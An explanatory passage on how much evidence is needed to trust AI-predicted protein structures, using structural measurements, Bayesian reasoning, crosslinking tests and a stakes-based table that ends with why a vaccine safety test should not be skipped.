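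The next step is to make the protein in the laboratory. X-ray scattering gives its radius of gyration, a measure of how far the atoms spread from the centre, which is typically about 14 Å for a compact chain of this length and about 34 Å for an unfolded one. Circular dichroism, which uses polarised light, estimates how much of the chain is helical. The AlphaFold2 model is 65% helix, the OmegaFold model 35% and the ESMFold model 10%. The protein is compact and about 62% helical, which rules out the OmegaFold and ESMFold models.

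This does not make the AlphaFold2 model right, because many other folds have about the same amount of helix. Suppose that each model started with a 15% chance of being right, which leaves a 55% chance that none was. If a correct AlphaFold2 model would pass these measurements 90% of the time, and 25% of proteins with some other fold would give the same results, then

0.15 × 0.90 / (0.15 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.25) ≈ 50%

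A more specific test uses the disagreement between the models. The biologist picks pairs of residues that touch in the AlphaFold2 model but probably wouldn't in another fold, replaces both residues in each pair with cysteine, and checks whether the two cysteines bond. If a correct model passes this test 90% of the time and a wrong one 10%, a pass raises the probability that the AlphaFold2 model is correct from about 50% to about 90%.

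Whether 90% is enough, or far more than necessary, depends on what the model is for:

| Use | Result of a wrong model | What would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which residues to mutate first | A few weeks of wasted work | The three original models |
| One entry in a survey of thousands of orphans | An error that nobody notices | An entry of "no confident model", and experiments on a random sample |
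| Choosing drug compounds to make against the protein | Months of wasted chemistry | An experimental structure with a compound bound |
| The only reason to omit a safety test | Possible harm to patients | The safety test |

For the first use, the biologist could have started on the day the models arrived. The three folds suggest different mutations, and testing those mutations would help the biologist choose among the folds.

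This much work is impractical for every protein in a survey. When the networks find no confident structure, researchers can record that result without calling the protein disordered. They can then test a random sample of the proteins they do classify. If all 30 proteins in a sample are classified correctly, the error rate among all classified proteins is probably below 10%.

Even a 90% chance of the right fold is not enough for drug chemistry, because a model with the right fold can still misplace the side chains in a pocket. The company would want an experimental structure with one of its compounds bound. At 120 residues, the protein is small enough for NMR if it will not crystallise.

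The last use is the most dangerous. Vaccine antibodies could harm patients if they also attached to a human protein with a similar surface. Suppose the company compares the AlphaFold2 model with human proteins, finds nothing similar and wants to skip the laboratory test for such binding. In the FDA's terms, the model's influence and the decision's consequence are both high. The company would need evidence that the network predicts the surfaces of orphans reliably, and too few orphans have measured structures to provide it. Testing the antibodies against human proteins would reduce the model's influence to low and the risk to medium, as measuring a sample of vials does in the FDA's example. The model could still help the company decide which human proteins to test first.
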